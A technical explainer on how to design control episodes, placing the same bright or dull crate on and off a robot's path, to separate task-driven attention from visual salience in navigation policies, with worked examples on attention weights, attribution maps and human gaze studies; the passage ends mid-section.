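# Control episodes for telling task-driven attention from visual salience in robot navigation policies

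## How navigation policies process a scene and how their attention is read

A navigation policy is a learned program that turns camera images and a goal into movement commands. Its behaviour comes from training, not hand-written rules, so engineers who want to know why a robot steered left or stopped often lay a heat map over the camera image. Warm colours mark the regions that counted most in the computation, and engineers say the policy "attends to" those regions. They can check such descriptions with control episodes. An episode is one run of the policy from a start position until it reaches the goal, fails or someone stops it. A control episode matches a test episode in everything except the one factor under test.

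Suppose a robot drives down a grey corridor towards a bright red crate that blocks its way, and the policy's heat map lights up on the crate. The map may show that the policy is about to steer round the crate because it is task-relevant, meaning that changing it would change what the robot should do. But the crate is also the only red thing in the corridor, which makes it visually salient, meaning that it stands out whatever the task. A policy that responds to strong colour wherever it appears would produce the same map. Pushing the crate against the wall, out of the robot's path but still in view, might separate these explanations, while studying the original map more closely will not. How to read the result depends on what the heat map measures, because researchers use "attention" for several different quantities.

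### From camera image to movement

*Less Is More* (Inglin, Frey and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact policy for a four-legged robot. The policy receives one colour image and a goal pose, given as two coordinates and a heading relative to the robot. It returns 50 waypoints, each with a position and a heading, that cover the next five seconds. A simple path follower moves the robot along them while the policy recomputes the whole path six times a second. When a person carrying a large mat stepped in the robot's way, it changed course, sometimes by walking sideways or backwards.

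Other policies use different inputs and outputs. *GemNav* (2026) accepts the goal as a picture of the destination, a position on the ground, or both. *ABot-N1* (2026) takes in the history of images rather than only the latest one, and outputs an arrival flag along with its waypoints. An episode ends when the policy signals arrival or the step budget runs out, and it succeeds if the robot's final pose is within a set tolerance of the true target. *Visual Navigation Transformer with Pose Attention* (Li, Romero and colleagues, 2026) uses four discrete actions in simulation: move forward 25 centimetres, turn left 30 degrees, turn right 30 degrees, and stop. The robot has 500 steps in which to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal. The output format affects what an experimenter can detect, because a slight change in the scene may shift 50 waypoints by a centimetre each without changing a choice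 among four actions.

Many recent policies process the image with a transformer, a type of neural network that works on a list of vectors called tokens. To make the list, the network cuts the image into square patches. Li and colleagues resize each depth image (an image whose pixels hold distances instead of colours) to 224 by 224 pixels and divide it into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. An encoder then turns each of the 256 patches into a vector of 384 numbers. At this stage, a crate in the scene is represented by the vectors of whichever patches contain parts of it.

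### Attention weights

Attention is the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens. A token that collects information has a query vector, and a token that supplies information has a key vector and a value vector. The network compares each query with every key and turns the results into weights by the formula that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced:

weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

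Q is a matrix with one query per row, and K is a matrix with one key per row. Kᵀ is the transpose of K, so QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which grows as the two vectors align. d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Softmax raises e to the power of each scaled dot product in a row and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights are positive and each row sums to one. The layer then uses these weights to average the value vectors. The formula divides by √d because vectors with more entries tend to give larger dot products, which would push softmax into a range where its gradients nearly vanish, hindering training.

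In the four-legged robot's policy, the image patches supply the keys and values, and 50 copies of the encoded goal, one for each waypoint, serve as the queries. The attention weights therefore form a table with 50 rows and one column per patch. Every row depends on the goal, so changing the goal can change which patches receive weight.

Not every attention layer in a navigation policy receives information about the task. The policy of Li and colleagues plans from depth images recorded on earlier visits to a building, and their published heat maps come from a layer that compresses each image into a single vector before the goal enters the computation. In one hallway image, the weights concentrate on the floor in front of a wall corner and on two open doorways. These weights would be identical for any goal in the building, so although they resemble route planning, they can only reflect what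 tended to be useful over the whole of training. Before testing a layer for task-driven attention, researchers have to check that information about the task reaches it.

### Three quantities under one name

Raw attention weights measure how much of each patch's value vector a layer mixes into its output. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation* (2025) shows such weights over real depth images with two pillars in view. The weights concentrate on the left pillar when the robot turns left and on the right pillar when it turns right, and they cover both when it goes straight. A transformer has many layers, and each layer has several sets of weights (called heads) and many queries, so making a single heat map requires choosing what to average.

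The other two quantities are attribution maps, which show how strongly each image region affects the output. Gradient-based maps measure how much a very small change in each region would change the output. In work on robot arms, *STAR* (2026) computes the gradient of the predicted action with respect to every pixel. For a drone policy, *CMRL* (2026) applies Grad-CAM, a method that weights a network's internal image features by their gradients, and reports the result as the network's "attention" to small obstacles and to the contours of large ones. Because these maps only measure the effect of very small changes, they can miss regions that matter. If a red crate is so obvious that a slight change in its color doesn't affect the output, its gradient may be close to zero even though the whole route depends on the crate.

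Perturbation-based maps measure how much altering a region changes the policy's output. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) blurs random parts of a robot arm's camera image, records the distance between the original action and the new one, and averages over many random blurs. This avoids the problem with tiny changes but introduces another that directly affects the red crate example. Blurring changes how the crate looks but leaves a blank wall looking like a blank wall, so the map can show low values over a wall that the policy relies on.

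Some methods fall between these types. *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* (Rajbhandari, Veda and colleagues, 2025) reports "attention" as SHAP values, which use a rule from game theory to divide credit for a decision among the input features. The simulated drones fly through tunnels containing columns and receive only optic flow, the apparent motion of things across the view. The values peak at the edges of the nearest column, which the drone has to avoid and where optic flow changes most abruptly. As with the heat map on the crate, the finding could therefore reflect either the task or visual salience.

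In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) multiplied attention weights by their gradients and kept the positive part. They compared this hybrid with raw attention on a vision-language-action model that controlled a simulated robot arm. Such a model is a robot policy built on a model trained on images and text, and it takes an instruction and outputs actions. At each replanning step, they masked the 10% of image patches ranked highest by the method being tested, and they counted how often the arm still completed its task. A lower success rate means the method had found patches the arm needed.

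| Patches masked (10%) | Success on Meta-World tasks | Success on LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Highest raw attention, early layers | 35.4% | 41.5% |
| Highest raw attention, all layers | 43.6% | 54.2% |
| Highest gradient-weighted attention | 18.8% | 59.5% |

Every map did better than chance, but the gradient-weighted map was clearly the best of the three on one set of tasks and the worst on the other. Averaging raw attention over all layers scored 8 to 13 points lower than averaging it over the early ones. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the second camera in LIBERO may let the policy make up for patches missing from the first. Given these differences, the statement "the policy attended to the crate" is incomplete without the kind of map and the layers used.

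Raw attention weights can also reflect artifacts of the network that are unrelated to task relevance or visual salience. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) overlaid a simulated household robot's raw attention on its three camera views and found the same few cells lit up in every frame of every episode. Twelve cells received 31.9% of all image attention. This happened because a few grid positions in the pretrained image encoder had abnormally large position codes (the vectors that encode each patch's location). Softmax weights must sum to one, and the network had learned to put surplus attention on those positions. Larchenko and colleagues added dedicated tokens to absorb the surplus and edited the faulty codes, after which the attention maps followed the objects and the grippers. They have no evidence that these changes improved the robot's performance.

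Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten models that answer questions about images and found that in seven of them, sinks held between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image. In four of those seven, the team edited the keys of the sink patches so that the patches no longer drew attention. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but the most-attended patch in the heat map, which had almost never fallen on the object in question, now did so in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. The other three of the seven used the information their sinks carried, so sinks are not always idle. For the corridor, this adds a third possibility, that the crate happens to stand where the network places surplus attention.

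### Attention share

A heat map has to become a number before anyone can compare two episodes. Attention share is the fraction of total attention that falls on one object's image region. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, compute it for robot arms from two ingredients. One is the attention on each patch, scaled so that all patches together sum to one. The other is an object mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. In simulation the simulator supplies the mask, and on a real robot a segmentation model can draw it. For an image of n patches,

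share = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ

where aₚ is the attention on patch p and cₚ is the fraction of that patch that the object covers, from 0 to 1.

In an example with four image patches and one query, the scores after division by √d are 1.79, 0.69, 0 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 6, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The crate fills the lower left patch and half of the lower right one.

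| Patch | Attention | Fraction covered by crate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Lower right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Upper left | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The crate's attention share is 0.7. The crate covers 37.5% of the image, so its share would be 0.375 if attention were spread evenly. The method assigns the crate half of the lower right patch's attention because the crate covers half of that patch. We cannot tell from the weights whether the crate or the floor beside it drew that attention, and smaller objects get more of their share from such partly covered patches.

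Real shares are usually much lower than 0.7. Darwish and colleagues gave a robot arm 87 unfamiliar instructions. The median share on the relevant object early in the episode was 0.26 when the arm engaged that object and 0.06 when it did not. They used gradient-weighted attention, but the same sum works for any map with no negative values, once it is scaled to total one.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sum attribution over each object in much the same way for agents that play video games. They warn that attribution maps are sensitive to an object's size, colour and edges. Attention share is sensitive to these too, and sinks also distort it. A sink patch outside the crate lowers the crate's share, while one behind the crate raises it for reasons unrelated to the crate.

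### Dull obstacles

The difference between the two explanations matters in practice because many obstacles are not red. The four-legged robot's policy still has trouble with glass doors, nets and piles of snow. *PixelNav* (2025) reports that its hardest cases arise close to walls, especially white ones without texture. The system in *VL-Explore* (2025) mistook a transparent water tank for open floor and tends to make the same mistake with blank walls. *Collision avoidance from monocular vision trained with novel view synthesis* (2025) describes a learned policy whose laboratory trials used a red sofa as the obstacle. The policy avoided collisions in office corridors, but outdoors it kept driving towards bicycles and grill gates.

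We would expect these failures from policies that respond mainly to conspicuous things, but they do not prove that the policies work this way. Glass and blank plaster are hard for any camera to detect, and even a policy that weighs obstacles strictly by their bearing on the route would hit a door it could not detect. Better sensors or sharper images may help a policy that cannot make out the door, but one that has learned to steer away from whatever stands out needs different training data, with dull obstacles in the path and bright objects beside it. Trials with red crates would not expose this reliance on conspicuous objects, because the policy would steer round the crates anyway.

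## What separates task relevance from visual salience

To build trials with dull obstacles in the path and bright objects beside it, an experimenter has to know each object's visual salience and its relevance to the route. A program can calculate salience from the image alone, but relevance also depends on where the robot is going, which moves it can make and what might happen next.

### Visual salience

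The usual measure of salience comes from research on human eye movements. Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues (2011), in *Eye guidance in natural vision*, describe the most influential version, a model that Laurent Itti and Christof Koch developed to explain what captures people's attention. The model compares each part of an image with its surroundings and produces separate maps for contrast in colour, in intensity (brightness) and in the orientation of edges. It then adds the maps together. If all three count equally,

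salience = (C + I + O) / 3

where C, I and O are the colour, intensity and orientation contrast at one place in the image, each on a scale from 0 to 1. To predict eye movements, the model selects the most salient place, suppresses it briefly so as not to get stuck there, and moves on to the next.

For the red crate in the grey corridor, the three values might be 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives a salience of 0.5. Painting the crate grey would reduce C to 0 and the salience to 0.2. Filling the corridor with other red crates would also make it less salient, because the model measures contrast with the surroundings, not colour itself. The formula doesn't include the robot's goal, so the crate is equally salient wherever the robot is heading.

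The original model also leaves out motion, which researchers added in later versions. Experimenters should run whichever version they use on the images that the policy receives. Li and colleagues' policy plans from depth images, which contain no colour, so a red crate is no more salient to it than a grey one of the same shape.

### Task relevance

An object is relevant at a given moment if moving or removing it would change the action that the task calls for. As a formula,

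relevance = d(a*(scene), a*(scene without the object))

where a* is the best action for the task and d is a distance between two actions. For a policy that outputs 50 waypoints, d could be the average distance between matching waypoints. If the crate blocks the corridor, and going round it shifts 20 of the 50 waypoints by half a metre each, its relevance is 0.2 metres. If it stands well clear of the route, its relevance is zero. In simulation, a planner with a complete map can compute both routes, but in a real building the experimenter usually has to judge what the robot should do.

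A perturbation-based attribution map also compares actions with and without an object, but it compares the policy's own actions, which may be wrong. If a policy can't detect glass doors, the map would show nothing at a glass door, even though the door is highly relevant.

Removing objects one at a time can understate their relevance. If two crates stand one behind the other in a doorway, removing either one leaves the doorway blocked. Each crate then has a relevance of zero, although together they force a detour. The experimenter has to remove both at once to measure their effect.

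### Objects that are hard to classify

Whether a crate just beside the path is relevant depends on how much clearance the task requires. Suppose a robot half a metre wide is driving down the middle of a corridor two metres wide, and a crate half a metre wide stands against the left wall. The gap between them will be 25 centimetres. If the robot must stay 20 centimetres away from obstacles, it can carry straight on, and the crate is an off-path obstacle. If it must stay 30 centimetres away, it should move 5 centimetres to the right, so the crate is slightly relevant. For a robot limited to 30-degree turns, the best available action might be the same with or without the crate.

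A landmark can be relevant to the task without blocking the robot's path. If the instruction is to turn left after the blue door, moving the door further down the corridor also moves the turn, whereas the same door has no effect on the route if the goal is a pair of coordinates. The landmark matters because of the information it gives the robot, so a* must be the best action given what the robot can find out. If a* came from a planner with a complete map, the door would wrongly count as irrelevant.

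A bystander standing still at the edge of the corridor leaves the route clear, but the robot can't know whether the person will step out. A careful robot would slow down, and it would have no reason to if the person were absent, so the bystander is relevant even while standing still. How relevant depends on how likely the person is to move and how bad a collision would be. Uncertainty alone isn't enough to make something relevant. *The role of uncertainty and reward on eye movements* (Sullivan, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) reports that drivers in a virtual task monitored the speedometer more closely when its reading was very uncertain, but only if it also had a high priority or was tied to reward.

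Warning signs are made conspicuous so that people notice them, which means their visual salience and task relevance go together. A policy trained in buildings with yellow warning signs may therefore learn to respond to yellow, and heat maps of ordinary scenes can't show whether it has learned to respond to anything else about the signs. People don't detect signs by conspicuousness alone. *What controls attention in natural environments?* reports that when drivers in a virtual environment had to detect Stop signs that were visible only for limited periods, their success depended heavily on their instructions and on the local visual context.

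### Where people look while walking

Human gaze provides the best-known evidence that the task can override salience. In *Task and context determine where you look*, Rothkopf, Ballard and Hayhoe (2007) had people walk along a path in a virtual environment and gave them different combinations of objects to approach and avoid. They compared where people looked with the predictions of a salience model and with random looking. According to Tatler and colleagues, only 15% of fixations (pauses between eye movements) landed on the background, while the salience model predicted more than 70%. People also looked at different parts of the objects depending on what they had to do with them, consistently enough that Rothkopf and colleagues could predict the task from the fixations.

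The dependence of gaze on the task is stronger evidence than the gap between 15% and 70%. A salience model can fail because it measures the wrong image features, and a better one might have put less weight on the background. But no model that uses only the image can explain why people look at the same scene differently when their task changes.

Salience predicts gaze a little when people look at photographs. One test checks whether a salience model scores a place people looked at higher than a comparison place, so guessing would be right half the time. In the studies that Tatler and colleagues review, salience models were right about 55% to 65% of the time, and even this small advantage could disappear when the viewer's task changed. In everyday tasks, people often look at places with nothing salient in them. Before putting an object on a counter, for example, they look at the empty spot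 where it will go. Attending to a bare patch of floor might likewise help a navigation policy do its task.

There is some evidence on the other side. *The effect of task on visual attention in interactive virtual environments* (2019) compared people who were navigating, searching for something or just looking around, and reports that navigation relied more on intensity contrast than the other two activities did. This correlation doesn't show whether contrast itself guides people's eyes as they move, or whether the places they need to look at, such as a lit doorway at the end of a corridor, tend to be brighter or darker than their surroundings.

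Studies of pedestrians come closer to a control episode, because they compare people on a collision course with people who are not. *Task-related gaze control in human crowd navigation* (Hessels, van Doorn and colleagues, 2020) summarises two of them. In the earlier study, Jovancevic and colleagues (2006) had participants walk among virtual pedestrians, some of whom turned towards the participant for one second. Participants looked at these "colliders" more often than at the others, but the difference disappeared when participants also had to follow a leader.

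A pedestrian who turns towards you also moves differently in your field of view, so the extra looks could have been a response to motion. The result with the leader counts against a purely automatic response, since the colliders moved the same way in both conditions. It doesn't rule one out, because watching the leader left less time to look at anyone else. In the 2009 study by Jovancevic-Misic and Hayhoe, which used real people, participants began after a few encounters to look at likely colliders before the colliders changed course, so those looks can't have been a response to the change.

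Hessels and colleagues had eleven people wearing eye trackers walk through corridors against a stream of 38 others. In the first round they only had to avoid collisions, and in the second they also had to press a button to indicate whether oncoming people made eye contact. With the added task, they looked at heads more and at bodies less, but they walked about as fast and still avoided collisions. Everyone did the rounds in the same order, so familiarity with the crowd may have contributed. Still, they avoided collisions while looking at bodies less, so some of their looks at bodies in the first round were probably unnecessary, which would mean that an object can attract attention without affecting the route.

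People can also avoid obstacles that they hardly look at. In *Gaze when walking to grasp an object in the presence of obstacles*, Voudouris and Brenner (2025) asked participants to walk into a room with two small obstacles on the floor and pour the contents of one cup into another. Participants often looked at the floor near the obstacles and relied mainly on peripheral vision and memory to avoid them. In *Coordination of gaze and action during high-speed steering and obstacle avoidance*, people steered between trees and through hoops at about 12 metres per second. They avoided collisions while looking at trees only about a quarter of the time. In a second experiment, people looked at trees 18% of the time when the trees were dense and 7% when they were sparse.

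These findings limit what we can infer about navigation policies from human gaze. A person can point the sharp centre of the eye at only one place at a time and has to leave the rest to peripheral vision. A transformer can put weight on every patch of an image at once, so it doesn't have to choose among them. The human experiments show that researchers can separate task from salience by holding one fixed and changing the other, but we can't use their results to predict what a trained network will do in the same situation.

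### Selection history and reward

In 2012, Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes objected that dividing attention into salience and current goals leaves out selection history, the effect of what a person has previously attended to or been rewarded for. Someone who has earned money for finding red objects may keep looking at red things after the payments stop, even if they don't stand out and are irrelevant to the current task.

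Zhang and Cao (2026), in *From Visual Search to Movement Control*, put all three influences into one model. For each item on a screen,

priority = w_S × salience + w_G × goal + w_H × history

where the goal term measures how well the item matches what the person is looking for and the history term measures how recently the target appeared in that place. They fitted the weights to data from 333 people who searched for a shape such as a green circle, using only the first fixation of each trial. The weights came out at −0.05 for salience, 1.34 for the goal and 2.09 for history. Their sizes depend on how the model scales each term, so they don't prove that history matters more than the goal. But history clearly had an effect, even though the target's location was random and its previous location was no help in finding it. Salience had almost none. When one of the wrong shapes had a unique colour,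 people in the held-out test group looked at it first on 7.5% of trials, compared with 14.6% for an average wrong shape. They had apparently learned to avoid it.

Zhang and Cao then built a simulated agent on the same principle. It had to reach a goal in a square arena 800 pixels wide without hitting moving obstacles. In one test, they gave it a memory of earlier goals and made 70% of the goals appear on the left. Before the next goal was visible, the agent drifted an average of 39 pixels to the left, while an identical agent without memory stayed near the centre. The drift disappeared when goals were equally common on both sides. Zhang and Cao use "salience" for the threat of collision in each direction, which is task relevance under the definitions above.

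The objection is stronger for a trained network than for a person, because training shapes nearly all of the network's responses. If a policy encounters 1,000 red objects during training and 900 of them block its path, steering away from red would be right nine times out of ten, so the policy might learn to do it. If it later attends to a red poster on the wall, that attention isn't task-driven in the sense used here, because the poster is irrelevant to the current route. But the policy may be responding to a colour that used to signal obstacles rather than to the poster's contrast.

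If attention to the red crate stays high after an experimenter moves it out of the path, something other than the crate's position on the route is drawing attention, possibly its contrast or an association learned in training. Testing an equally conspicuous crate in a colour that never signalled obstacles during training would help distinguish these explanations. If the policy attends to the red crate but not the new one, a learned association is the better explanation. The distinction also affects the repair, because developers can remove the correlation in the training data that produces such an association.

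### Game-playing agents and human gaze

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared human gaze with the attribution maps of agents at several stages of training on six Atari video games. They made the maps by blurring one small region of the screen at a time, and used a second network to predict where expert players look. They also compared the agents' maps with two control models, one that measured only motion and one based on the Itti-Koch salience model.

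Maps from trained agents had an average correlation of 0.320 with human gaze maps, where 1 means that two maps rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Untrained networks already reached 0.170.

An untrained network has random weights, so the resemblance between its attribution map and human gaze can't come from learning the game. A likely explanation is that blurring hardly alters a plain background, so even a random network's output changes more when the blur falls on a high-contrast object. The things players look at in these games also usually stand out from a plain background. A navigation policy's attribution map could highlight a red crate for the same reason. Running the same method on an untrained copy of the policy would show how much of the crate's attention share arises without learning.

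As training went on, the agents' maps became more like human gaze and their scores rose. Guo and colleagues found that the score had an average correlation of 0.813 with similarity to human gaze, 0.404 with similarity to the motion model, and −0.258 with similarity to the salience model. The 0.813 is weak evidence on its own, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The comparison with the control models is more informative because it suggests the agents were moving away from simple salience and towards what mattered in the game.

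Some of the games have a problem that doesn't show in the averages, though. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the score correlated at 0.664 with similarity to human gaze and at 0.641 with similarity to the motion model. Because the player has to watch a moving ball, it is hard to tell from this game whether an agent has learned to follow the ball or to follow motion. The agents also received greyscale images, so colour could affect them only through differences in brightness.

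Relevance also depends on how far ahead an agent plans. Guo and colleagues varied the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values future rewards compared with immediate ones. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents with a discount factor of 0.9 focused on approaching enemies. Agents with higher values also attended to the oxygen gauge, which is relevant to the game but doesn't require immediate action. The agents with a discount factor of 0.9 scored 15% higher than those with the default of 0.99.

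Guo and colleagues treat their maps as a source of hypotheses and recommend testing those hypotheses by changing the scene. One reason for such tests is their finding that, in Ms. Pac-Man, the agents' attention was more like human gaze than usual just before they lost a life. In one example, the agent attended to the ghost but still ran into it.

### When task-driven attention misses a hazard

Attending only to what the task requires can be dangerous. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) shows this with vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. The study follows an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to report a gorilla that the experimenters had inserted into the image, though many had looked straight at it.

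Shin gave four models written descriptions of scans that contained both a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung. The models had to work up the nodule in detail. In a separate test with images, Shin placed a yellow star on chest scans and asked the models to count the ribs.

| Model and instruction | Reported the life-threatening problem (text) | Reported the yellow star (images) |
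|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, narrow task | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, narrow task | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, narrow task | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, narrow task | 53% | 50% |
| All four, asked to report everything | about 100% | 79% to 96% |

The star was conspicuous, and the models could usually report it when asked to report everything, so poor vision doesn't explain why they left it out. The image set had flaws, including duplicated scenes and two pictures that weren't chest scans, but the pattern held when Shin excluded them. Stronger models didn't always do better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the life-threatening problem in nearly every text case, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of them.

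Shin measured what the models reported, not their attention weights. A model could have processed the star fully and then left it out because nobody asked about it. The outcome may be the same for a patient or a robot, but the fix would be different, since a model that detects a hazard but doesn't report it or act on it doesn't need better vision.

People on foot show a similar effect. In *Exploring the challenges of avoiding collisions with virtual pedestrians*, participants spent less time looking at an approaching pedestrian when they had a second task while walking. This agrees with the 2006 experiment, in which following a leader removed the extra looks at colliders.

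In navigation, whether an object is relevant depends on how broadly the experimenter defines the task. If a robot's task is only to follow a person, a shelf that is about to topple may count as irrelevant until it falls. The shelf is already relevant if the task includes avoiding harm, as is a bystander who may step into the robot's path. Designers can't list every hazard in advance, so some attention to conspicuous objects away from the path may be useful, and experimenters shouldn't treat all of it as a defect.

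Shin's remedy was a second model that checked each report for omissions. In 24 test cases it recovered every finding the first model had left out, and it raised three false alarms in 24 other cases with no hidden hazard. A robot could similarly run a separate hazard check that doesn't depend on its goal, so its safety wouldn't rest entirely on what the navigation policy attends to.

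## Placing the same obstacle on and off the path

When the obstacles are people, a heat map can be ambiguous in the same way as the red crate's. *Narrate2Nav* (2025) presents heat maps for a policy that drives among people. In two scenes, one indoors and one outdoors, the policy's map highlights the people blocking the robot's path, while the maps of three other policies often highlight irrelevant parts of the scene or all of it. But people stand out from floors and walls, so the policy's map might highlight them just as clearly if they stood beside the path.

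In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) marked the relevant regions by hand at 200 decision points for four models that follow written instructions. They checked where the top 1% of pixels in perturbation-based attribution maps fell. Depending on the model, 48% to 66% of those pixels lay in the marked regions, so a good deal of each model's sensitivity lay elsewhere. It is hard to tell why, because the marked and unmarked regions contain different things. A staircase, for example, differs from a blank wall in contrast as well as in relevance. An experimenter can remove the difference in content by using the same obstacle twice, once on the robot's path and once off it.

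### Building the matched episodes

In this example, a robot half a metre wide has to cross a wide hall to a goal straight ahead, and the obstacle is a red crate one metre wide and one metre tall. The experimenter first runs the robot without the crate and records its route, camera images and attention. This baseline shows where the crate must stand to block the robot, and how much attention the policy gives to bare floor. Research on human gaze uses a similar baseline. *Target position and avoidance margin effects on path planning in obstacle avoidance* reports that people walking to a target with nothing in the way looked mainly at the target and only occasionally at the path. With an obstacle present, they also looked at the path and at the margin they left around the obstacle.

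In the second episode, the crate stands on the recorded route, far enough ahead for the robot to go round it. In the third, it stands the same distance ahead but 1.5 metres to the side, which leaves 75 centimetres between the crate and the passing robot. The experimenter keeps the lighting, the floor and wall textures, the robot's starting position and heading, and the goal the same in every episode. If the policy makes random choices, every episode should start from the same random seed. The background also affects the crate's salience, and running a salience model on both images would show whether the crate is about equally salient in both positions.

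Before comparing attention, the experimenter has to check that the crate changes the best route only when it stands on the path. The route should bend around the on-path crate and be the same with the off-path crate as with no crate.

Distance from the route is a poor substitute for this check. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) asked people to steer a dot through mazes, some of which were designed with obstacles far from the best path but highly relevant to planning it. A crate in the hall could be relevant in the same way if it blocked a shortcut through a side door. The robot would never go near the crate, but removing it would change the best route.

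It also helps to know which obstacle placements change the policy's action. Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, found such placements for a small wheeled robot whose policy receives 180 laser distance readings from all around it. Their program adds virtual circles and rectangles to a recorded scan and searches for an arrangement that makes the policy choose a specified kind of action, such as reversing. At each angle, it can keep the nearer of the real and virtual readings, as if someone had put a new object in the room. They rebuilt some of these arrangements with cardboard boxes in a real room. Such a search can also find off-path obstacles, since a policy might brake for a crate three metres from its route.

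The camera images from the episodes stay comparable only until the robot begins to steer around the on-path crate, because its position and heading then differ between episodes. The experimenter can compare only the frames before that point, or can drive the robot along the start of the recorded route in every episode, stopping short of the crate, and log what the policy would have done.

### What each explanation predicts

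If the policy's attention depends only on task relevance, the crate's attention share should be high when it is on the path and about the same as bare floor when it is off the path. If attention depends only on visual salience, the share should be the same in both places, because the crate's colour and contrast with its surroundings are the same. If both contribute, the share should be higher than that of bare floor in both places, and highest on the path.

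In these predictions, "high" means high relative to the baseline episode, which has no crate. The experimenter can lay the crate's outline over the same part of the image in that episode and measure the attention share there. A share of 0.06 with the crate present would be high if the region received 0.01 without it, but unremarkable if the region received 0.05.

### Reading the four outcomes

If attention to the obstacle is high only when it is on the path, colour and contrast can't explain the difference, since they are the same in both episodes. Task-driven attention would produce this result, but so would a policy that attends mainly to the middle of the image, because an obstacle on a straight route is usually in the middle. Ruling that out takes further episodes. Even then, the result shows where the policy attends but not whether it uses what it attends to.

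High attention to the crate both on and off the path could reflect visual salience or a learned association with red. It could also mean that the policy has to process the crate to determine whether it blocks the route. A policy with no memory has to repeat this in every frame, so its attention to an off-path crate might never drop. The experimenter could compare attention to crates 1.5 and 3 metres from the route. If attention is lower at 3 metres, the policy is probably responding to the crate's position, perhaps with a wider safety margin than the task requires.

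The off-path crate may also attract attention because of what stands next to it. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the maze data of Ho and colleagues and found a similar effect in people. Participants who were more aware of an obstacle's two nearest neighbours also reported more awareness of the obstacle itself, with regression coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29. For the two furthest neighbours, the coefficients were both −0.13. The pattern held for both relevant and irrelevant obstacles, and a new eye-tracking experiment replicated it. A transformer could show a similar effect for a different reason, because a patch at the edge of the crate may also contain part of a doorway that the robot has to use. The off-path crate should therefore stand well away from doorways and other relevant objects.

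If attention is low in both places, the next check is whether the robot avoided the on-path crate. A robot that drives into it may have failed to detect it. If the robot goes round, the policy must be getting the information somewhere else, perhaps from the free floor beside the crate or from a layer that the map leaves out. The walkers studied by Voudouris and Brenner also avoided obstacles without relying on looking directly at them. Ten participants did 80 trials each, and the floor obstacles switched unpredictably between positions 55 centimetres apart, so nobody could repeat a memorised walk. Voudouris and Brenner conclude that people mainly look at places where they plan to touch or step on something, rather than at things that limit their movements. Similarly, a policy might attend to the gap it is about to drive through, and measuring that gap's share of attention would test this.

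Neither explanation predicts high attention only off the path, so this result suggests a problem with the scene or the measurement. The wall behind the off-path position may make the crate stand out more, or the crate may overlap an attention sink in the image. Attention can also shift with the direction of travel, as it did for the robot in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation*, so a policy that tends to drift to the right might attend more to a crate on the right than to one straight ahead.

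### Adding conspicuousness to the design

Comparing a single crate in two positions shows how much its share of attention depends on whether it is on the path, but not how much of the rest comes from visual salience. A two-by-two design adds a dull grey crate of the same size and shape and tests both crates in both positions. The policy has to be able to detect the grey crate, because otherwise a low share of attention might only mean that the policy could not detect it. The experimenter can confirm that it can by checking that the robot goes round the grey crate when it blocks the way.

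Suppose the four episodes give these attention shares.

| | Dull crate | Bright crate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On path | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Off path | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.20 | |

The path effect is the average on the path minus the average off it, which is 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12. The salience effect is the average for the bright crate minus the average for the dull one, which is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. Both factors appear to affect attention, and the policy gives the dull crate on the path more attention than the bright one off it.

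The design also shows whether the effects of position and colour depend on each other. In this example, moving a crate onto the path adds 0.12 whether it is dull or bright, so the effects add up. If the bright crate off the path had scored 0.06 like the dull one, colour would have made a difference only on the path. That would suggest the policy ignores bright objects until they are in its way. This may not be a fault, and it is very different from being distracted by bright objects wherever they are.

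The path effect of 0.12 and the salience effect of 0.08 are specific to these crates in this hall, so they don't show that task relevance matters one and a half times as much as salience in general. The salience effect depends on how bright the bright crate is, and a fluorescent one might have doubled it. The path effect depends on how large a detour the crate requires.

### What else changes when the crate moves

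Moving the crate off the path also moves it in the image, and this is the main weakness of the design. For a simple camera that faces straight ahead,

u = f x / z

where u is the crate's distance from the centre of the image in pixels, x is its sideways distance from the camera's line of sight, z is its distance ahead and f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 300 and x = 1.5 metres, the middle of the crate is 90 pixels from the centre when the robot is 5 metres away, and 225 pixels from it at 2 metres. An image 640 pixels wide ends 320 pixels from its centre, so the middle of the crate leaves the image at about 1.4 metres. As long as the robot drives straight, the on-path crate has x = 0 and stays in the centre.

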